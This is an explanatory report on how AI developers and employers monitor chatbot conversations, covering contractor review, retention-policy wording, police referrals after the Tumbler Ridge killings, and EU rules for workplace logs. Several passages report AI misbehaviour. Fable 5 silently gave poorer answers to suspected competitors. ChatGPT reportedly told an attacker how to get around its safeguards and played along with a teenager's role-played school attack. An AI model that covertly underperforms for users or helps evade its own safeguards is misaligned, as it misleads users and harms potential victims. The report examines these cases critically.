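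In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that outside contractors were reading ChatGPT conversations to check the product's quality, under an OpenAI programme called Project Lily. According to Tech Times UK's summary of the report, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the contractors judged whether ChatGPT had answered the question, whether it had been condescending or sycophantic, and whether it had used too many emojis. They worked separately from the teams that look for threats and self-harm.

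OpenAI removes identifying details before review but has acknowledged that some sensitive ones get through. Contractors reportedly also saw a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, including hobbies, background and possibly location. OpenAI's policy lets authorised staff and service providers see content to improve its models, and consumers can opt out of that use, so the policy probably allowed this. But one person involved told 404 Media that many users may not realise that people can read their chats. Users who do know about human review may still have expected its purpose to be detecting murder plots rather than tasks such as counting emojis.

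Meta faced similar questions a year earlier over contractors who saw personal information in people's chats with its AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Meta limits what contractors see, but that those working on AI personalisation may access some personal information under its published policies.

Some monitoring protects the developer's business. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that detects large-scale attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Fable also became less helpful if it detected someone trying to build a rival frontier model. Other safeguards switched the user to a weaker model, but this one took effect without any notice to the user.

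Anthropic had disclosed the hidden measure in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers and developers found the paragraph within hours and were furious. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make such measures visible to users, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Visible measures are an improvement because a researcher who gets a poor answer can at least tell why. But Anthropic apologised for hiding the measure, and a developer can still scan customers' requests for signs of competition.

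The measure was there from launch, so this wasn't strictly drift, but it shows how easily detection can extend from hackers to competitors. A developer can nearly always find a safety reason to hinder a rival, as OpenAI did with distillation, and the reason may be a good one.

### One retention notice in three versions

Anthropic required businesses using its most capable models to accept 30 days' data retention. When it announced the models on 9 June, it promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. The research firm Forrester repeated this promise to corporate customers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. In November, Anthropic partly reversed the requirement by letting customers keep the data on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

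Anthropic also published a help page explaining the rule, originally Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, and revised it at least twice.

| | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Anthropic keeps business prompts | "for trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" | "to support our safety work" |
| What it writes about consumer chats | It already keeps them "for safety purposes" | It already keeps them, with no purpose given | The same as in July |
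| White paper on the threats and privacy controls | Linked | Linked | Neither linked nor mentioned |

"Trust and safety" is the industry's usual name for work against abuse, fraud and other misuse. The new phrase, "safety work", could also include research on how models behave, or training them to refuse dangerous requests, so it allows Anthropic somewhat broader uses of the retained data. But the difference is small, because the opening sentence of the June page already described the retention as "part of our safety work". An editor could have changed the phrase only to make the page consistent, without any change in how the data is used.

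Anthropic may have used the data in the same way throughout, even though the wording changed. The rest of the page supports that reading, since the July and October versions describe the same automatic deletion, small group of reviewers and log of everything the reviewers open. The white paper may have gone out of date when Anthropic began offering customers other arrangements.

Business customers still lose something, because the July and October versions of the page omit the promise not to use the data for anything unrelated to safety. In November, on its page about covered models, Anthropic referred readers to its general privacy pages for how it uses retained data. A hospital's lawyer who started from either page could easily miss the most specific commitment Anthropic had made. The hospital may have better protection in its contract, but its patients can't read the contract.

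The June promise ruled out advertising and training new Claude models, but not training a separate classifier to recognise attacks. Such a classifier would fit Anthropic's stated reasons for retaining the data, which iTnews gives as detecting novel attacks and reducing false positives. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether detecting customers who copy its models counts as safety. An outsider could settle these questions only with evidence of how the data is used, such as a published count of how often staff opened it and why.

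### What has held drift back

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treats some retroactive changes to privacy policies as illegal in themselves. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' details, rented them to marketers anyway, and then rewrote its policy to allow it. In 2023 the FTC acted against the genetic testing company 1Health, formerly Vitagene. 1Health had expanded the list of businesses that might receive customers' data and applied the change to people who had signed up under the old policy. The FTC charged that adopting the new policy was itself unfair, regardless of whether the company shared any data under it. In February 2024 the agency warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on people's data could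 be unfair or deceptive.

These cases give a developer a good reason to ask before it reuses old data, and they may help explain why companies tend to apply new terms to new conversations. But Gateway gave up only $4,608 and 1Health paid only $75,000, sums that would not worry a company like OpenAI, though an FTC order can also impose years of supervision. The rule also leaves a developer free to announce a broader purpose for future data. It does not address court orders, and it would be hard to apply to a company that kept the word "safety" but gradually broadened what it meant by it.

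Singapore's 2021 law required the government to stop collecting contact tracing data, and delete what it had, once a minister decided that the systems were no longer needed. The minister chose 5 January 2024. By 1 February the government had deleted the data and dismantled the systems, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Governments rarely give up working surveillance systems, so the expiry clause deserves some credit. However, the law left the date to the minister, and nearly three years passed before the minister set one.

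The deletion was not quite complete. The police will keep the TraceTogether data from the 2020 murder case indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence, even though Tan had said the police got nothing useful from it. In February 2023, Mothership (2023) reported that the health ministry had deleted all identifiable data from its servers, but the 2024 statement shows that the government had kept registration details so that it could restart the systems quickly. Both statements could be true if the earlier one covered only the health ministry. Chng (2024), in *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency*, argued for an audit, which would have resolved the discrepancy.

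AI developers mostly set expiry dates for individual records. Anthropic's notices give no date on which its 30-day retention rule ends or comes up for review. Deletion is still the strongest protection available, because nobody can find a new use for a deleted prompt. Its main weakness is that a court can suspend it, as the New York Times case showed.

According to Kornweitz, Koops proposes that organisations regularly check what a system is doing. If its function has crept, they should either argue openly that the change fits the system's purpose or limit the change. The GDPR's compatibility test is a similar assessment, made before data is put to a new use.

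The original purposes are often too vague to compare with a new use. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) finds this problem in the purposes that websites list for advertising cookies, such as "Use limited data to select content". If purposes are too specific, however, no new use would be compatible with them. The paper suggests a layered notice, with a short statement for most readers and more detail underneath. An AI developer could put "we look for fraud, hacking and violence" at the top and a dated list of what its classifiers search for below.

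Other researchers would build the assessment into the software, so that the software pauses when a use looks incompatible and waits for a person to approve it. Kornweitz objects that stopping a system can hurt people, for example if they need it to issue their documents. This is a serious problem for a benefits office, but less so for an economist who can wait a week to study last month's prompts.

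Sweden eventually expanded preventive surveillance despite two assessments that had advised against it. In the early 1970s it allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the measure to citizens and found that further exceptions were "out of the question". Another inquiry reached much the same conclusion in 1989. But in 2007, after the attacks in New York, Madrid and London, the government extended preventive surveillance and cited the old exception as proof that the practice was not new.

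Careful assessments therefore prevented drift for about 35 years, until the politics changed. An AI developer's assessment is likely to be weaker, because the company that wants the new use also judges it. Outside bodies have sometimes reversed drift. A 2012 Swedish law let law enforcement agencies approve their own access to records of people's communications. After a ruling by the EU's highest court, Sweden moved that power to prosecutors in 2019. Naarttijärvi doubts that prosecutors are independent enough, but considers the change an improvement.

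The four questions are easier to apply when an organisation keeps its old notices online. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) is dated 18 May 2026 and links to the previous version. Anthropic's June help page gave its age only as "Updated yesterday", which is no use to someone who finds a copy months later. The later versions had no list of changes, so a customer who wanted to know what had changed would have needed to save a copy in June.

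Keeping a version history of a policy takes little effort, and it makes quiet rewording riskier because journalists and competitors can compare the texts. But it can't reveal a new use that the old wording already allowed. A reader who had compared every version of OpenAI's policy would have known that service providers might see some conversations, but not that hundreds of contractors were grading them for tone.

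## Whether monitoring findings should go to the police

Most new uses of stored conversations have little effect on the person who typed them. A *referral*, in which a developer reports a user to the police without a court order, can send armed officers to that person's home. Referrals are also the hardest case for purpose limitation. Developers scan conversations to enforce their terms of use, which they can do by closing an account. Reporting the user serves a different purpose, preventing a crime. Still, few people would want a company to keep quiet about a murder plot because its privacy notice mentioned only account bans.

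The GDPR doesn't require AI providers to report monitoring findings to the police. Under one of its recitals, an organisation has a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible crimes "in individual cases". A single report about a dangerous user fits that description well, but regular reports from a system that scans everybody fit it less well, even if an employee reads each case first.

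### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who over several days had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper summarising a Wall Street Journal report, some employees saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company closed the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

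Staff from several departments also met that summer to review about ten cases and decide the threshold for reporting to the police. According to Mint, investigators wanted to report far more than the 15 to 30 cases a year that OpenAI typically referred. The legal team and, reportedly, chief executive Sam Altman wanted more privacy for users. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school attack, but not a teenager in Texas who role-played one with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a map of his school. As far as employees know, the Texas teenager has not hurt anyone.

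On 10 February 2026, the user from British Columbia killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account and reported it to the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company and were disappointed after the meeting by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

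In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI would now refer the account it had closed in June, because its criteria no longer required a user to mention a target, a method and a time. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI began to loosen its threshold before the killings but did not apply the new threshold to accounts it had already closed.

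In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to re-examine every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether it should go to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request is understandable, but granting it would be a much bigger change of purpose than adopting a new rule for new conversations. OpenAI's reviewers had already read many of those messages and decided that they did not justify a report. It is also hard to call a threat from eleven months ago imminent.

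Altman apologised to the town in a letter for not alerting the police. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, alleging negligence and wrongful death, among other things, and thirty more followed in September. The province of British Columbia sued in California on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI should have warned the police (Bruno 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was responsible.

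It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the killings. The police had already visited the home several times over the user's mental health, most recently in spring 2025. They had also taken guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have made them more cautious about the guns, or it might have led to one more visit. US prosecutors allege that the user discussed preparations with an accomplice on another company's service, starting in November 2025, five months after the ban.

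The attack came eight months after the flag, so OpenAI's leaders may have applied the word "imminent" correctly. But the employees who wanted to report her were right about the danger. This suggests that the threshold was bad, at least for a user who was dangerous but not about to act.

### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

In 2025, OpenAI said that reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives a fuller account. Trained staff review a flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, close the account or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible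 risk" to other people. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

So OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" but become more flexible about what counts as evidence of imminence. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral. Offering one beforehand would be hard, since warning a suspect could defeat the purpose of the referral, but the company could tell people afterwards if the police found nothing.

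On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, more than 25 times the highest figure in the earlier press accounts. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement omitted which countries and agencies received the reports, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests, and how the total compared with any earlier quarter.

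The two figures probably show that OpenAI reports people much more readily than it used to, although the older one comes from unnamed insiders and may count cases differently. They don't show that ChatGPT's users have become more dangerous or that the additional reports were justified. OpenAI's incentives have also changed, because a missed case can now bring dozens of lawsuits, while an unnecessary police visit does the company very little harm. Fear of being sued would raise the number of referrals, as would better detection.

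Comparing government requests with OpenAI's voluntary disclosures also shows how much the purpose of the monitoring has changed. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, government agencies requested the content of users' data 146 times in the first half of 2026 and made another 28 emergency requests. OpenAI volunteered more cases than that in the following three months.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian-language bzh.life report citing the German newspaper Bild, seems to describe the same case. A 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT that he intended to abduct and kill his former girlfriend. An employee read the flagged messages, OpenAI told the FBI, and the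 FBI told local investigators. The court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning a gun. This is close to the best case for a referral, because there was an identifiable victim and a judge examined the evidence.

The other report is less reassuring. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer, Rijo reports, denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission matters, because ChatGPT played along with the Texan teenager, and a reader who saw only one side of such a conversation could misjudge who was leading it. OpenAI also has a reason to prefer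 that nobody reads ChatGPT's replies, since people are suing it over them.

### The duty to warn

People who argue for referrals usually compare developers with therapists. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Reasonable care could include warning the victim or calling the police.

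A developer whose employee has read a credible threat is in a similar position. It knows something the potential victim doesn't, and making a phone call takes almost no effort. Its responsibility might even be greater than a therapist's if its product helped with the plan. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) relays a magazine's report that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker how to get around its own safeguards.

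But a therapist has met the patient, has clinical training and can ask another question. A reviewer at OpenAI has only a stranger's text and may not know whether "I" is the user or a character in a story. Therapists also wait for patients to tell them things, whereas a developer searches the conversations of people who never thought they were confiding in anyone. The analogy therefore supports a duty to act on what reviewers have already read much more than it supports a duty to search. A law that punished companies only for ignoring what they knew, though, would tempt them to monitor less.

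The Supreme Court of Canada applied a version of this test in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), when it allowed a psychiatrist to disclose what a defendant had told him despite legal privilege. The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious injury, and imminence. It added that a threat could be urgent without a specific date. On that reading, the fact that the Tumbler Ridge attack was still eight months away would not necessarily have ruled out a report to the police.

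### What unnecessary reports cost

In the internal debate that Mint describes, OpenAI pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit causes a young person and their family. The visit can do worse harm than that, particularly if the person is in a mental health crisis and the officers expect someone violent. An officer who has read only a short, alarming excerpt may also treat a novelist or a bored teenager as a suspect.

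About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Under its published policy, OpenAI decides whether to call the police based on danger to others, and it directs suicidal users to crisis services. But a suicidal user who has read that ChatGPT reports people to the FBI may not know about that distinction, and may decide to tell it nothing.

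Some evidence from therapy suggests that this loss of trust could lead to deaths. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that homicides rose by about 5% in US states that required therapists to warn about potentially violent patients. Patients might have stopped talking about violent thoughts, or therapists might have avoided patients who had them. The estimate is uncertain because homicide rates change for many other reasons, and it may apply less to chatbots, which can't treat violent patients as therapists can. It is still a reason not to assume that more reporting makes people safer.

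*C'est officiel*, from the French site CommentCaMarche, objects that OpenAI can decide to act without a judge or a warrant, and that only OpenAI knows the criteria it uses to judge whether a threat is credible. The police could ordinarily be required to justify a demand for someone's private conversations to a court, but when the company volunteers them, that check comes later or not at all.

OpenAI has some milder options than going to the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such conversations. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These measures would be better than doing nothing in a case like the Texan's, but they are little use against an adult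 who opens another account.

### How many harmless people a detector would flag

Serious violence is so rare that even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who are planning nothing. The example below is illustrative, and all of its inputs are assumptions:

- 800 million people use a chatbot in a year. (Altman gave this figure for ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025.)
- One in a million of them, or 800 people, is planning serious violence.
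- The software flags 90% of those 800 people.
- The software is 99% specific, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else.
- A quick human review and then an in-depth investigation each keep 90% of the dangerous users and clear 99% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 720 | About 8 million | About 1 in 11,000 |
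| After a quick human review | 648 | About 80,000 | About 1 in 124 |
| After an in-depth investigation | 583 | About 800 | About 42% |

Sending the software's flags straight to the police would be unreasonable. Human review would greatly improve the result, but more than half of the people reported would still be harmless, and the process would miss 217 of the 800 dangerous people. If each quick review took five minutes, the reviews would also occupy more than 300 full-time employees.

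The example probably overestimates the accuracy of human reviewers, because it assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. A realistic murder scene that the software wrongly flags may also mislead the reviewer. The result also depends heavily on what proportion of users are dangerous, which nobody knows. If it were one in 100,000, about 88% of the final reports would concern dangerous people. At one in ten million, only about 7% would.

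OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter amount to roughly one for every four million users, if it still has about 800 million. Its process is evidently far more selective than the software in the example. That is some comfort to ordinary users, but they can't tell from the rate whether 20 or 180 of those referrals were right.

### What the law requires

US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material only once they know about it, and does not require them to search for it. There seems to be no equivalent federal duty to report threats of violence. The federal law on stored communications permits a provider to disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving death or serious injury requires disclosure.

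The EU goes further in Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this covers a private conversation with a chatbot, because lawmakers wrote the rule with services such as social networks in mind.

Canada's main proposal is Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34*, it would set up a Digital Safety Commission and make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful output, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. The duties listed there do not include reporting users to the police. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* describes a requirement for crisis intervention protocols in cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. Bruno explains that chatbots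 would have to interrupt certain crisis conversations and direct the user to human help.

The bill would probably cover ChatGPT and Claude. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* finds that both meet four of the five parts of its definition, and the remaining part requires only that people be able to use the system to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The bill would probably not cover an assistant that a company restricts to its own staff.

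None of this will take effect soon. The bill had not passed its second reading by late September, according to Western Standard's *Marc Miller says online safety bill raises ‘fine line’ over legitimate discussion*, and Global News expects that setting up the regulator will take 18 months after the bill is approved. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also wants changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by CityNews, thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough.

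A compulsory reporting rule would also raise constitutional questions. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. A law that made companies search private conversations on behalf of the police would put both rights at much greater risk than the bill does. Bruno adds the practical objection that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police.

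### Evidence that could settle the dispute

People disagree about referrals partly because they value privacy and safety differently, and partly because they are guessing about facts that OpenAI and the police could find out. The most useful facts would be the outcomes of the 200 referrals. For each one, the police could record whether they found a real plan, a person who needed help or nothing, and whether their visit caused any harm. Convictions alone are a poor measure, because a successful early intervention might leave nothing to prosecute.

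The outcomes of referrals can't show how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. Finding that out would require following up a sample of cases just below the threshold, such as the Texan teenager's. A much less intrusive version of Solomon's request could have done this. OpenAI could apply its new criteria to a year of old flags, count how many decisions changed, and let an independent researcher check which of those users later faced charges for violence, without giving the other users' names to the police. Attacks are rare, so even a year of cases might not settle how many lives a lower threshold saves, but it would give a much better idea of how many extra people would be reported.

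Outside tests can also find missed cases. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Those alerts are separate from police referrals, but the result gives reason to doubt that OpenAI detects everything it intends to.

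OpenAI has published this kind of evidence for child abuse images. Its new classifier flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while detecting the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Its flags are therefore about twice as likely to be correct. Threats are harder to score than images because a reviewer can't confirm what a user would have done.

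OpenAI sends reports of child abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to the police. A similar intermediary for threats of violence could apply one threshold to every developer, record the outcomes and re-examine a random sample of the cases that companies dismissed. It would need to work within hours, and it would hold an extremely sensitive collection of conversations, so it would need a narrow purpose of its own. But its reviewers could decide whether to call the police without worrying about a lawsuit.

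## When employers and public agencies monitor the AI they use

Far more people use AI at work, where their employer both keeps the logs and sets their pay, than will ever be reported to the police by a developer. A deployer can hardly check whether an AI system works without recording what people do with it. A hospital that saves its booking chatbot's conversations to find mistakes also learns which patients swore at it and which receptionist kept overruling it. A recruiter's logs show how each applicant answered, and a benefits office's show what claimants asked before they filled in the form.

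Employees' logs also contain a lot that has nothing to do with work. Harmonic Security, which sells software for controlling how staff use AI, analysed about 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions. Salivio (2026) reports in *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study* that 45.6% of the personal use was on plans that employers paid for. The research group Epoch AI found that 76% of people with an employer-provided subscription use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, which presumably leaves about a quarter who use it mostly for personal tasks. A log that a company keeps to protect its passwords may well include an employee's questions about a divorce or a worrying lump.

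AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, further mix personal and work information in monitoring logs. An agent rearranging an employee's meetings might read a calendar entry for a fertility clinic, and the log would then include the appointment even though the employee never mentioned it to the agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act does not adequately protect personal data when agents work across people's private and professional lives.

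### What EU law requires of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the AI Act's rules for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend its use if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights, and report serious incidents. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. An organisation whose high-risk system helps make decisions about people, such as job applicants, must tell those people too.

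Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, but Article 26 doesn't limit what else they may do with them. For employers, the limits come from the GDPR.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to a regulator. A bank must do this for AI that scores borrowers, but usually not for AI that scores its own staff.

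The GDPR's data protection impact assessment fills much of that gap. It covers the purpose and necessity of the processing, the risks to people and the safeguards. European regulators treat systematic monitoring and employees' weak position as two signs of high risk, and two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. Since July, deployers that need both assessments have been able to reuse parts of the GDPR assessment in the other.

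The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI also delayed the two AI Act duties:

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk | Since May 2018 |
| Monitoring, logs and notice (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and judging staff, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
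| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | From 2 December 2027 |

A general chatbot for staff mostly falls outside Articles 26 and 27, because drafting emails isn't a high-risk use. However, the software that monitors the staff may be high-risk, depending on how the employer uses the results.

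### A bank looks for leaked passwords

Suppose a bank gives its staff a chatbot. Programmers sometimes paste in a file that contains a password or an access key, so the bank scans every prompt for these and keeps the prompts for six months. Then the head of a lending team asks for her team's logs to see who uses the chatbot well and who asks it things they should already know.

Her request would probably fail the GDPR's compatibility test. Finding passwords has little to do with judging loan officers, staff expected a security check, and they could lose a bonus or their job. She could ask her team to consent, but European regulators rarely accept employees' consent as freely given, since it is hard to refuse the person who writes your appraisal.

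The bank could permit or prevent this use in advance through three pieces of text:

| | To prevent it | To permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | "We scan prompts for passwords and access keys so that we can replace them. We do not use the results to assess anyone's work." | "We also use prompts to assess how well staff use the chatbot", with the measures the bank will use and why it needs them |
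| Access rule | Only named security staff can open the logs. Managers learn about a leak only if they must help to fix it | Managers see monthly figures for their own team. Personnel staff must approve any reading of a prompt |
| Notice | What the scanner looks for, who sees a match, how long the bank keeps it, and what happens to someone who leaks a password | All of that, plus what managers see, how it affects appraisals and how to challenge it, before the bank collects the first prompt |

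Even the permissive version might be unlawful. The bank would still have to show that it needs the prompts to judge performance, and prompts are a poor measure of performance. An analyst who asks forty basic questions about spreadsheets may be learning fast, and a colleague may ask none because they use a personal account.

In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, which covers cases like this, the UK's ICO says employers should know why they are monitoring, tell workers about it and choose the least intrusive method that works. Its older employment code allowed employers to use monitoring data for a second purpose if it revealed something no employer could reasonably ignore. If the bank's security staff come across a prompt about moving customers' money, they should be able to report it, but that doesn't entitle them to look for lesser faults.

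The notice has to cover the reading of messages as well as the rules on using the system. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had dismissed him for sending personal messages from a work account. The company had banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages.

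The bank could avoid most of the argument by storing less. To replace a leaked key, the security team needs to know only the account, the time and which key it was. If the scanner deletes everything else, there is no other data for the lending manager to request. The bank could also warn the employee before the prompt is sent. EU data protection regulators recommended that design for outgoing email in 2017 because it gives the sender a chance to cancel.

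### How a security scanner can become a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class AI that systematically monitors or evaluates workers as high-risk, even if the results don't affect anyone's pay. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. The draft excludes AI that an employer uses only to protect company assets or to meet a legal duty, such as logging transactions under market abuse rules. It also excludes tools that alert only the worker to a possible mistake, unless the employer designed them to increase the worker's output.

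The bank's scanner is therefore not high-risk while it only looks for passwords, but it becomes high-risk if the bank also uses it to produce performance scores for the lending manager. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, but Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that this exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people's work or behaviour.

From December 2027 the bank would then have to give its staff the notice that Article 26 requires. It would satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to banks. More seriously, Article 25 treats a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one as the system's provider, so the bank could take on the developer's duties. The original developer normally has to help with these duties, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The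 bank's lawyers would therefore have a good reason to turn the manager down.

Two gaps remain. The AI Act does not cover a manager who reads the logs without using AI, although the GDPR still applies. The second gap concerns security products, many of which give each employee a risk score to spot people who might steal data. The Commission lists employee risk profiling as an example of monitoring behaviour, which would make these products high-risk, but their purpose is to protect company assets, which would exempt them. The draft does not settle which of these prevails, and employers will prefer the exemption.

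### Alerts that go to the employer

Under the newer systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, business customers store the prompts themselves and receive the alerts. This keeps a bank's secrets from the developer, but it gives the bank's staff no protection from their employer. The bank's security team, unlike a reviewer at Anthropic, can look up who typed a strange prompt and start disciplinary proceedings the same afternoon.

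Customer storage can also create a log that nobody had before. A bank with zero data retention might have kept no prompts, but under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards it must keep every one for 30 days. Nothing in the published design seems to stop the bank from searching the whole log, including prompts that Anthropic's software never flagged.

German works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. They used it through their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did with it. The ruling suggests that a works council would have a much better case against a chatbot whose prompts are stored on the company's own systems.

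Legal responsibility may move to the employer along with the data. The Council of the European Union's draft of the GDPR amendments would treat information as personal data only for organisations reasonably likely to be able to identify the person. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in September 2025. An alert about "account 4417" would then be personal data for the bank, but might not be for a developer that can't find out who uses the account.

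Mistakes also become more serious, because an employer that acts on a false alarm may dismiss someone, whereas a developer may close a customer's account. The employee would have to appeal to the organisation that disciplined them. At a minimum, the employer should show the employee the flagged prompts and hear their explanation before deciding anything.

### What employers have done with such records

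There is little evidence on how often employers read staff prompts. Recent surveys mostly cover what employees type into AI, and no European regulator seems to have published a decision about an employer reading those prompts. The closest decisions concern other kinds of monitoring. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the Lombardy region €50,000 over its handling of employees' email metadata and web browsing logs, which it had kept for a year. In December 2024 France's authority fined a property company €40,000 for using software that timed employees' inactivity and regularly captured their screens. Prompts reveal more than browsing logs because people explain themselves to a chatbot, so an employer that kept every prompt for a year without a good reason would probably be penalised too.

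Fortune (2026) describes a US school where staff could read what students and teachers wrote in an online learning system. A colleague printed out a teacher's comments to her students and criticised her casual tone. A few months later, the school did not renew the teacher's contract. She doesn't know why, and the comments may have played no part. But she had written them for her students, and she said the episode made her "quite paranoid". Someone whose employer reads their chatbot prompts could easily end up in the same position.

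Some employers already treat AI use as part of job performance. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who led Microsoft's developer tools division, had told managers to consider AI use when assessing staff. That August, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had dismissed engineers who had not started using AI tools and had no good excuse. An employer can find out who has logged in without reading any prompts, but judging how well people use AI is much harder without reading them, so requests like the lending manager's are likely to become common.

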